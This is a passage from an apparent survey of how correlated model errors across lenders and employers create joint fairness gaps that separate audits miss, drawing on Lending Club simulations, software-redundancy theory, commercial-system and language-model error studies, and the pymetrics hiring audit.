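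In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to describe achieving equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They argue that this happens because researchers measure fairness only as a difference between groups, and they propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. They discuss single systems, but a regulator could apply the same idea to a whole market. If the two lenders together were allowed to miss at most 10% of qualified borrowers in any group, they would comply before the correction and after either correction that approves more of group 1, but they would break the rule if they refused more of group 0.

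Lenders may still have a reason to level down. Suppose each group also has 1,000 unqualified applicants, and each lender wrongly approves 10% of them. If each lender approves a random half of the applicants it had refused in group 1, it gains 100 good borrowers and 450 who won't repay. If it instead refuses a random one in nine of the applicants it had approved in group 0, it loses 100 good borrowers and avoids 11 who won't repay. A lender trying to minimize mistakes would therefore refuse more of group 0.

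The answer changes when most applicants are qualified. If 900 of 1,000 applicants from group 1 are qualified, the coin tosses would add 90 good borrowers and 45 bad ones. Approving more of group 1 would then reduce total mistakes, although a bad loan usually costs a lender more than a good one earns. The number of applicants who would repay can therefore affect whether a correction helps one group or hurts the other, even if the miss rates are the same.

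### When a correction takes away someone's only offer

Gradwohl and colleagues also construct a case in which the lenders serve different borrowers and the correction leaves some qualified people worse off. In a version with invented numbers, each group has 1,000 qualified borrowers. Everyone in group 1 applies to both lenders, while everyone in group 0 can reach only one of them. The classifiers miss no one in group 0. In group 1, each lender misses 100 people, and no one is missed by both.

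All 2,000 people can get a loan. Both lenders still fail the equal opportunity test, because each has a miss rate of 10% in group 1 and zero in group 0. If a lender has only its model's yes-or-no answers, it can eliminate the misses in group 1 only by approving every applicant from that group, qualified or not. Refusing one in ten of the people it had approved from group 0 would also equalize the miss rates, and is usually much cheaper.

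Both lenders then pass their audits, but 100 qualified borrowers from group 0 lose the only offer they had. Group 1 gains nothing, because everyone in it already had at least one offer. The joint gap rises from zero to 10 points. Unlike in the earlier example, the increase comes entirely from making some people worse off.

The example relies on the assumptions that decisions in group 0 are perfect and that misses in group 1 never overlap. Its assumption about access is more realistic, and differences in access can matter a great deal when there are many lenders. Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad simulated a market with 20 lenders and 100,000 people in *Systemic Fairness* (2023). When everyone applied to every lender, the gap between the groups was small because nearly all qualified people found a loan. When members of the disadvantaged group applied to only three lenders, chosen at random, fewer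 of them found one and the gap grew.

A lender could avoid the harm in the invented example by collecting better data on group 1 and training a more accurate model. With fewer misses to equalise, it would have less reason to refuse anyone from group 0. Post-processing is attractive partly because it doesn't require collecting new data or retraining the model.

### The Lending Club experiments

These examples show that a correction can widen the joint gap, but not how often it does. To find out, Gradwohl and colleagues used about 890,000 loans from 2007 to 2015 from Lending Club, an American company that began by matching borrowers with investors online. They compared borrowers with and without a mortgage, using mortgage status in place of a protected characteristic such as race.

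In each run, the researchers trained two classifiers to act as competing lenders, measured the joint gap, adjusted each classifier to satisfy equal opportunity, and measured the gap again. They did this 500 times for each size of training set, in four set-ups. The lenders used either logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics to get a score, or a decision tree, which sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions. Some pairs learned from the same loans, and others learned from separate sets of loans that differed by loan term.

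With 100,000 training examples, the first three set-ups gave these results:

| Lenders' models | Training data | Runs in which the joint gap widened | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and decision tree | Same | 30.0% | 26.2–34.0% |
| Logistic regression for both | Different | 15.6% | 12.6–19.0% |
| Logistic regression and decision tree | Different | 17.4% | 14.2–20.6% |

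In the fourth set-up, the gap did not widen in any run of this size. With only 300 training examples, the gap widened in about 79% of runs in each of the first two set-ups.

Correcting both models therefore left the market no fairer in enough runs to matter, but with plenty of data it widened the gap in only a minority of runs. The results from small training sets may be more relevant to the groups that fairness audits are meant to protect, because lenders often have little data on those groups. But some of the failures with 300 examples may have a simpler cause. A lender with so few examples can't estimate its miss rates well, so its adjustment may not equalise them even at that lender.

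The percentages also include every increase, however small. In a sample run, the joint gap rose from 0.0208% to 0.444%, a 21-fold increase that still left it below half a percentage point. If each group had 10,000 qualified borrowers, the difference in the number without any offer would have grown from about 2 people to about 44. When a gap starts so close to zero, almost any change in the classifiers will widen it.

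Gradwohl and colleagues report on their conference poster that when the gap worsened, it often grew by a large factor. An online summary of their paper lists average factors of 19, 1.3 and 3.1 for the three set-ups in the table. A few runs that began with almost no gap could produce an average as high as 19. A regulator would need the average joint gap before and after the correction, in percentage points, and each group's joint miss rate.

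None of the four set-ups tests the shared-vendor case, where the correlations would differ most between groups, so the experiments may understate how large a joint gap can become. The data also cover only loans that Lending Club made, so they don't include outcomes for qualified people it refused, and both simulated lenders learn from borrowers one real lender had already chosen.

Mortgage status is a convenient substitute for race or sex, but the results might differ for a real protected group. According to the poster, many more experiments supported the findings, and the main insights also hold for two other fairness tests, equalized odds and demographic parity. Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group, whether or not its members are qualified.

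### When lenders start with different miss rates

The simulations by Ray and colleagues are more encouraging about competition. Each of 1,000 people has some probability of repaying a loan, and the disadvantaged group's probabilities are lower on average. A lender estimates each person's probability with some error and approves anyone whose estimate is above its cutoff. Over 50 rounds, borrowers who repay become slightly more creditworthy and those who default slightly less so. The gap between the groups in the share of qualified people who got a loan was smaller with two lenders than with either alone.

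This seems to contradict Gradwohl and colleagues' finding that competition can increase inequality, but the starting points are different. Gradwohl and colleagues begin with lenders that have equal miss rates in both groups, so a second lender can't reduce a gap that doesn't exist. In Ray and colleagues' simulations, each lender already misses more qualified people in the disadvantaged group. If the lenders' mistakes are independent and the groups' miss rates are a and b at both lenders, the joint gap is:

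a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b)

Adding a second lender multiplies the original gap by a + b, the sum of the two groups' miss rates, so the gap shrinks whenever that sum is less than 100%. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 3. But the disadvantaged group becomes worse off in relative terms, since its members go from being twice as likely as the other group's members to be left without a loan to being four times as likely.

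Ray and colleagues also simulated lenders that judged the disadvantaged group less accurately, and compared several corrections. With a moderate cutoff, making both lenders as accurate for this group as for the other narrowed the gap, and more qualified people got loans. Making them less accurate for the other group also narrowed the gap, but this was again levelling down, because fewer qualified people got loans than before the correction.

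With a high cutoff of an estimated 80% chance of repayment, better accuracy for the disadvantaged group instead produced the widest gap of all the options and the fewest loans to qualified people. Many people who would have repaid had true probabilities below the cutoff, and an inaccurate estimate sometimes pushed them above it. A more accurate lender refused them more reliably. In this case, lowering the cutoff would help more than improving the model.

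### When only some firms make the correction

Regulators rarely get every firm to change at once. In another of Ray and colleagues' simulations, one lender used a stricter cutoff for the disadvantaged group and the other used a stricter cutoff for the advantaged group, so the two biases partly offset each other. If a regulator corrected only the second lender, the advantaged group could get loans more easily, while the disadvantaged group would still face a stricter cutoff at the first lender. The gap between the groups would widen even though one lender had become fairer.

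Applicants may also change where they apply. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulated a job market with 50 employers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrived, everyone looking for work applied to one employer, and each employer hired ten people. The disadvantaged group scored slightly lower on average. Some employers hired the highest scorers, while others gave the disadvantaged group a fixed share of their jobs. The study compared hiring rates rather than miss rates because comparing hiring rates is common in practice.

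If people applied at random, each additional employer that adopted the fairness rule moved the market equally far towards equal hiring rates. If applicants moved towards the employers most likely to hire them, progress was much less even. In one version, the disadvantaged group made up a quarter of the population, and employers that followed the rule gave it a quarter of their jobs. The first 80% of employers to adopt the rule closed only about half the gap in hiring rates, and the last 20% closed the rest. When the disadvantaged group made up half the population, the first 80% made no difference.

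The gains disappeared because members of the disadvantaged group moved to employers that followed the rule, while other applicants moved to employers that did not. The employers without the rule then hired even fewer people from the disadvantaged group than before.

Dai and colleagues also tried a rule that matched each employer's hires to its own applicants instead of to the whole population. When the disadvantaged group made up a quarter of the population, hiring rates became equal once about 30% of employers had adopted the rule, so partial correction worked better than its share of the market would suggest. But the disadvantaged group stopped applying to employers that had not adopted the rule, and the market became segregated.

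Under the first rule, this movement also made separate audits less informative. Applicants kept moving until each group's chance of being hired was the same at both kinds of employer. An auditor who compared the groups' hiring rates among each employer's applicants could therefore find the same impact ratio at an employer that followed the rule and at one that ignored it.

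## Whether separately trained models miss the same people

Separate training does not guarantee that lenders' models will make independent mistakes, although much of the case for leaving a shared vendor assumes it will. If some qualified people are hard for any model to recognise, two models can miss the same people even though their developers shared nothing.

### The varying-difficulty model

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs such as flight controls safer, they proposed that several teams write the same program independently and that the programs vote on each answer. The proposal depended on two programs rarely failing on the same input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), showed that this assumption could be too optimistic even if the teams never communicated. In its model,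 θ(x) is the share of programs that would fail on input x if every programmer who might have done the job wrote one, and it is higher for difficult inputs.

In lending, x is a qualified applicant, and θ(x) is the chance that a newly trained model misses that person. This chance reflects whatever varies between lenders, such as which past borrowers are in their records. A group's miss rate, β, is the average of θ(x) across its qualified applicants.

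Suppose two lenders train their models separately but in the same general way. The chance that both models miss applicant x is θ(x) × θ(x), because the two trainings are independent. The joint miss rate J is the average of θ(x)² across the group, which equals the square of the average plus the variance, as it did for Dwork and Ilvento's colleges:

**J = β² + Var(θ)**

The lenders' mistakes are independent only if θ is the same for everyone. The two-classifier formula gives their error correlation as ρ = Var(θ) / [β(1−β)]. The colleges' admission decisions were themselves random, but here the randomness comes from training, and each trained model may always give the same answer about the same person.

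Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent. The tosses are independent within each condition, so the coins are correlated only because they share the condition.

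A small variance can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails on 2 of every 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five programs voting by majority would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed spread in difficulty, it would take 17 programs to do as well.

The formula gives the average overlap across all pairs of models that lenders might have trained. A particular pair may overlap more or less, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs could by luck fail on entirely different inputs. Their model therefore explains why overlap is likely, but an auditor would still have to measure it for the lenders being audited.

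### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson reported an early test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

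The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their separate failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those tests and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, these two programs would probably not have failed together even once in a million tests.

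About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The programs may have shared faults because some parts of the problem were harder than others, or because testing catches unusual mistakes more easily and leaves the common ones behind. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to include debugging, which can make each program more reliable but may also make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

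### A joint gap without a vendor

The same model shows how groups can have different joint miss rates when every lender has its own classifier. The table gives the joint miss rate for four groups, each with a miss rate of 10% at every lender:

| Chance of a miss within the group | ρ | 2 lenders | 3 lenders | 5 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 2% for half, 18% for half | 0.07 | 1.64% | 0.29% | 0.009% |
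| 100% for one in twenty, 5.3% for the rest | 0.47 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% for one in ten, zero for the rest | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Every lender would pass an equal opportunity audit comparing any two of these groups. If the lenders have equal miss rates in both groups, β² cancels and the joint gap between two lenders is the difference in variance:

**joint gap = |Var₀(θ) − Var₁(θ)|**

The subscripts refer to the groups. If the risk is 10% for everyone in group 1, but 2% for half of group 0 and 18% for the other half, the gap is only 0.64 percentage points. If every model instead misses the same tenth of group 0, the gap is 9 points, the same as in the shared-vendor example.

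An auditor who saw only the decisions could not tell this extreme case from a shared vendor, but the remedies are different. Switching one lender to a model with independent mistakes lowers the joint miss rate if the cause is a shared vendor, but switching doesn't help if every model that lenders know how to train would miss the same people. Adding lenders doesn't help these people either. In the third row, two lenders already remove most of the joint misses that more lenders could remove, because every lender would refuse the same 5% of the group.

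A lender could still help by using a different method. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces Var(θ) in the formula. Suppose one method misses 18% of half the group and 2% of the other half, while another method does the reverse. Each misses 10% of the group overall, but both miss the same person only 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of the time, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent.

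### Why some people are hard for every model

A model can judge applicants only by the information it has about them. Suppose lenders know only whether an applicant's credit history is long or short, and that 90% of applicants with long histories would repay, compared with 60% of those with short ones. Each lender approves a category of applicants if at least 75% of its past borrowers in that category repaid. Any lender with enough data will refuse everyone with a short history, including the 60% who would repay. If 10% of a group's qualified borrowers have short histories, all these lenders will miss the same 10%.

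More training data would not correct this, and less can reduce the overlap. If each lender has records of only 20 past borrowers in each category, it approves applicants with short histories only when at least 15 of its 20 past borrowers with short histories repaid. The chance of that is about 13%. The average miss rate hardly changes, at 9.8%, but the joint miss rate for two lenders falls from 10% to 7.7%. In this example, then, models are less alike when they learn from few past borrowers, although having little information about each applicant makes them more alike. But lenders with almost no data on a group may all apply rules learned from other groups, and then they are likely to misjudge the same people.

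Similar bias in the training labels is another plausible cause. If managers at many companies underrated employees with foreign degrees, models trained on their performance ratings would learn to reject applicants with foreign degrees, even if the companies shared no data. An audit that used the same ratings to decide who was qualified would treat many of these rejections as correct.

Experiments by researchers at two insurance companies illustrate how shared information can lead models to make similar errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, leaving a different characteristic out of each. The errors of every pair of models were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest when the missing characteristics were unimportant, such as the number of households in the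 district, because both models could still rely on location and income.

Using different algorithms on the same data sometimes made errors less correlated. On a set of small photographs, Li and colleagues found that the errors of two convolutional networks, a type of model designed for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other types of model. On financial news, however, the errors of eight language models from different developers were more widely correlated. None of these experiments compares demographic groups, so they show possible sources of correlation but not of a joint gap.

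### Shared training data and base models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share more components fail the same people more often. They first varied the training data, comparing models all trained on the same sample of people with models each trained on different people from the same population.

They used three datasets: 1,000 German credit contracts, US census records covering 3.6 million people, and records of 21,790 American law students. They trained four kinds of model and repeated each experiment 25 times. For each arrangement, they calculated the ratio of actual to expected joint failures.

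Models trained on the same people generally had a higher ratio than models trained on different people, but the two groups' individual error rates were almost identical, so an audit of accuracy would have found no difference. The effect was inconsistent, and in some cases models trained on different people overlapped as much or more. The two groups became more alike with larger samples, as one would expect, because two large samples from the same population contain much the same information.

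Each model in these experiments predicted something different. The census models, for example, predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The results therefore describe people who are hard to predict in several respects, and may understate the overlap in errors between two lenders that both predict repayment.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. They adapted CLIP, an image model, to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone shared the most mistakes, although the researchers had expected the adapted models to share more. They suggest that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs,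 which CLIP's much broader training helped the adapted models avoid.

The method of adaptation also affected the overlap. A developer can train a simple classifier on the output of an unchanged foundation model, or adjust the whole model for the new task. Training only a classifier produced more overlap for both CLIP and RoBERTa, a language model. But with RoBERTa, a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as adjusting all of them. The number of components two models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail the same people.

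Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a version of their ratio for groups, but it does not measure the correlation between errors within each group. They multiplied the models' failure rates in each group, averaged the products, and divided by the product of the overall failure rates. In the shared-vendor example, both lenders miss 10% of each group, so every product is 0.01 and the ratio is 1, although the joint miss rates are 10% and 1%. The ratio is 1 whenever each model has the same failure rate in every group.

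In the census data, the ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1, while the ratio for individuals was higher. The models therefore failed the same people more often than racial differences in their error rates could explain. The researchers would have had to calculate the individual ratio separately for each racial group to find out whether this overlap was greater for some groups than others.

### Commercial systems

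The models in those experiments were built for research. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined systems that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell to other businesses. They compared three competing systems on each of 11 datasets. The tasks were recognising spoken commands, recognising facial expressions, and classifying text as positive or negative.

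In every dataset, all three systems were wrong together more often than independent errors would predict. These are four of them:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
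| Chinese food-delivery reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The companies disclose little about how they built these systems, so Toups and colleagues could not tell how much of the overlap came from shared data or components, but they could test whether difficulty explained it. Ten people had labeled each facial expression in the table's second dataset. The systems failed together more often on images that people disagreed about, but they also failed together more than chance would predict on images where all ten people agreed. An image may therefore be hard for every model even when people find it easy to label.

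Toups and colleagues also fitted a version of the varying-difficulty model with only two levels, hard and easy. To match the data, about a quarter of the cases typically had to be hard, with failure rates around 3.5 times the average. If the same were true of two lenders that each had a miss rate of 10%, a quarter of qualified applicants would face a 35% chance of a miss at each lender, and the rest about 1.7%. The joint miss rate would be 3.1%, three times the rate for independent errors. Nobody has shown that lending has the same spread, but the calculation illustrates how much a moderate difference in difficulty could raise the joint miss rate.

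Improving one system did little for the people whom all of them failed. When Amazon's error rate on the food-delivery reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, its system corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both competitors also got wrong. But it made new errors on 78 others that both competitors got wrong, so the number of joint failures stayed the same. Across all the datasets, cases that the other two systems had got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. A separate audit of the improved system would find fewer errors, but it wouldn't show that most of the corrections went to people whom at least one other system already classified correctly.

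These 11 comparisons do not separate the results by demographic group. For that, Toups and colleagues turned to medical images.

### Skin lesions and skin tone

The images show 656 skin lesions, which doctors had classified as cancerous or benign by biopsy. Toups and colleagues compared two models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two dermatologists. ModelDerm is publicly available to other developers, while DeepDerm comes from academic research. The researchers divided the images into three groups by skin tone and compared how often both models were wrong with how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

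Both models failed on the same patients more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by 8.2 percentage points, for the darkest skin, but 1.5 points less often for the lightest. A patient with dark skin who sought a second opinion from the other model would therefore have gained less protection than one with light skin. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but their overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

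This study comes closest, of those discussed here, to measuring what determines the joint gap. Within one group, the difference between the actual joint failure rate and the rate under independence is the covariance, the ρσ₁σ₂ of the two-classifier formula. But the researchers counted missed cancers and false alarms together, so errors can overlap simply because one kind of lesion is harder to classify. Suppose two models each miss 60% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of benign lesions, and their errors are independent within each type. If a quarter of the lesions are cancerous, both models are wrong on 9.75% of the images, whereas multiplying their overall error rates gives 5.1%. A group with a different proportion of cancers could have a different excess, even if the models had the same error rates on each type of lesion in both groups.

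Comparing joint miss rates would require the same calculation for cancerous lesions alone, which would leave few images. The three groups average about 220 images each, so an excess of 8.2 points represents about 18 images. The models were also less accurate for the darkest skin, which a separate audit could have found. The result is good evidence that the overlap between models can differ by race-related characteristics, but it does not show a joint gap between models that would pass separate audits.

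The dermatologists' answers offer some evidence that difficulty plays a role. On the 356 images that both dermatologists classified correctly, the models' errors overlapped no more than chance would predict. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, the models were both wrong more often than chance would predict, but they were also both right more often. Difficulty alone does not obviously explain that pattern. Toups and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on the same few misleading features when an image contained little useful information.

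### Language models that read résumés

Employers can ask a general-purpose language model to rate applicants, so two firms that buy from different developers may still get similar judgements. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

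These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer once both are wrong. They don't show how often both are wrong, so they are not error correlations in the sense of ρ. A lender can be wrong about a qualified borrower only by refusing the loan, so any two lenders that are wrong about the same qualified borrower give the same wrong answer. The figures are more useful as signs that models have learned similar things. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection between them.

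Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models that shared neither. On the first set of questions, a model's accuracy mattered more than its developer. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may become more alike.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. To measure errors, they subtracted a human rating from the model's rating for 450 of the pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for two such models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

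That correlation probably overstates how often the models are wrong together. If a person rates a strong résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly will seem to make the same mistake. Still, these data include some independent judgement of each applicant, while the hiring records of the vendor pymetrics include none.

In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to its model. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, far fewer than with a shared model but far more than with independent choices. Restricting firms to one company's models, or to the newest model from each company, raised that share only slightly.

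These are shares of all applicants, including some whose résumés were poor matches for the job. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another simulation that used the human ratings and gave each firm one job to fill. The highest-rated applicants were least likely to find work when all the firms used the same language model. They did best when firms used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, so a regulator who only told firms to use less similar models could leave good applicants worse off.

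Studies of other tasks find similar correlations. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 50% chance will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

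Neither of these results separates people by demographic group, and Kim and colleagues do not report their hiring results by group either. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion across groups in hiring. But exclusion can also be unequal because each model rejects more of one group, which a separate audit would find. To attribute unequal exclusion to shared errors, researchers would have to compare groups with equal miss rates and show that the models miss the same qualified people more often in one group than in the other.

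## What one vendor's hiring decisions show

Hiring records seldom track an applicant across employers, so most evidence on shared errors comes from benchmarks and simulations. The main exception is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained four years of recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. They could see what happened when the same person applied to several of pymetrics' clients.

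They report that many of the company's models recommended far fewer Black and Asian applicants than others, and that more people were turned down everywhere they applied than chance would predict. The evidence for the first finding is strong. The calculation behind the second is correct, but it is weaker evidence about shared vendors than it first appears.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in its database, so the classifier picks out applicants who play like current staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes these staff more narrowly as high performers,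 whom pymetrics identifies with the employer's help.

The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 becomes "recommend". On average, pymetrics recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers made the final decision, but each position drew about 2,400 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that managers rarely looked at anyone pymetrics did not recommend, and they count "do not recommend" as a rejection.

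Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics keeps a player's results for 330 days. If someone applies to a bank in March and a manufacturer in September, both applications normally depend on results from the same session.

The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not change or block their findings.

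### Adverse impact, one position at a time

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's recommendations and found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their own data. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, for Black applicants compared with white ones. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

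| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The percentages cover only those of the 1,746 positions where enough applicants reported their race. With hundreds of tests, some positions would fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82.

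Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the flagged positions, and pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more of these if it had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group at each position. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with less than 6 in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, the average gap at flagged positions was about 25 points. These averages may be somewhat too high, because they use whichever group did best at each position as the benchmark, and a small group can do best partly by luck.

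The researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Differences between men and women were rare. When the researchers combined race and sex, they found that 43.84% of Black women's applications had gone to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This is a harder standard to meet, though, because it compares Black women with the group with the highest selection rate among a larger number of groups.

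The company had tried to prevent this. Wilson and colleagues audited its source code and confirmed that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule and did not deploy models that failed. But the test used a pool of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group. Applicants for a particular job may differ from that pool, so a model that treated groups similarly in the test may not do so among those applicants. The company also said that it monitored its models on real applicants after deployment, but the audit did not examine that monitoring.

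Bommasani and colleagues do not know what caused the disparities. In Smith's *Q&A* with the researchers (2026), Sarah Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence, but she guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may see risk differently. She also guesses that the staff whom the models learn from were probably not very diverse.

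Some accounts of the study go beyond its data. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot show an increase, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to a flagged position, but 26% is the share of their applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

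Adverse impact at 82 positions does not mean 82 violations of US law, because an employer can defend a test as job-related. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory test was available. Some of the jobs may also have been outside the United States. Only 16% of applicants said they lived there, more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London.

### How pooling hides the difference

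An average over many positions can look acceptable even when the results at a minority of them are not. Suppose a vendor screens for four positions, and each receives 100 applications from each of two groups. At three positions, the vendor recommends 60% of both groups. At the fourth, it recommends 60% of group 1 and 32% of group 0, an impact ratio of 0.53. In the pooled data, it recommends 240 of 400 applicants from group 1 and 212 of 400 from group 0, for a ratio of 0.88, which passes. This is close to what happened at pymetrics, where about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with an average gap of 29 points.

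Stanford HAI gives a different explanation, in which opposite biases cancel out. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, its recommendations can look balanced on average. Some cancellation may have occurred, but strong reversals were rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

Pooling can also mislead when groups apply for different jobs. Here both positions fail the four-fifths test, but group 0 does better in the pooled data because most of its members applied to the position that recommends more people:

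| | Group 1 recommended | Group 0 recommended | Group 0's rate divided by group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position B | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Pooling by occupation was enough to hide most of the problem at pymetrics. A pooled ratio fell below 0.8 in only one occupational category, architecture and engineering. A vendor-wide audit of the kind New York City allows would therefore have missed nearly all of it.

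This first finding supports separate audits if auditors examine each position individually. An employer with enough applicants could have found the disparity from its own records alone.

### Applicants with no recommendation anywhere

The second finding does need records from several positions. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Most people never faced the risk of being passed over for several positions, because 84% of applicants applied only once. The 4% is about 21 people, since only 522 people had ten applications, compared with 35,712 who had exactly four.

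To decide whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would happen if the positions' decisions were unrelated. Suppose one person applies to firms X, Y and Z. The baseline replaces her with three randomly chosen strangers, one applying to each firm, and asks how often all three would be rejected. If the positions reject shares r₁, r₂, … of their applicants, the answer for someone who applies to k positions is:

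baseline = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The researchers averaged this over the positions people applied to. As a rough illustration, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The observed rates were significantly above the researchers' baseline for every number of applications.

A few of these rejections came from the same model. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, and 142 pairs of employers that shared a model. A person who applies to both employers in such a pair gets the same score twice, as the group 0 borrowers did in the example of the two lenders. But very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the excess must have other causes, such as different models giving similar weight to the same stored results.

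### Other reasons for the excess

Replacing one applicant with several strangers also removes every difference between people. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any position and the other half have a 60% chance. Each position then rejects 40% of its applicants, and the baseline for four applications is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. But if the four decisions about each person are independent, the share rejected everywhere is:

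(0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) / 2 = 6.6%

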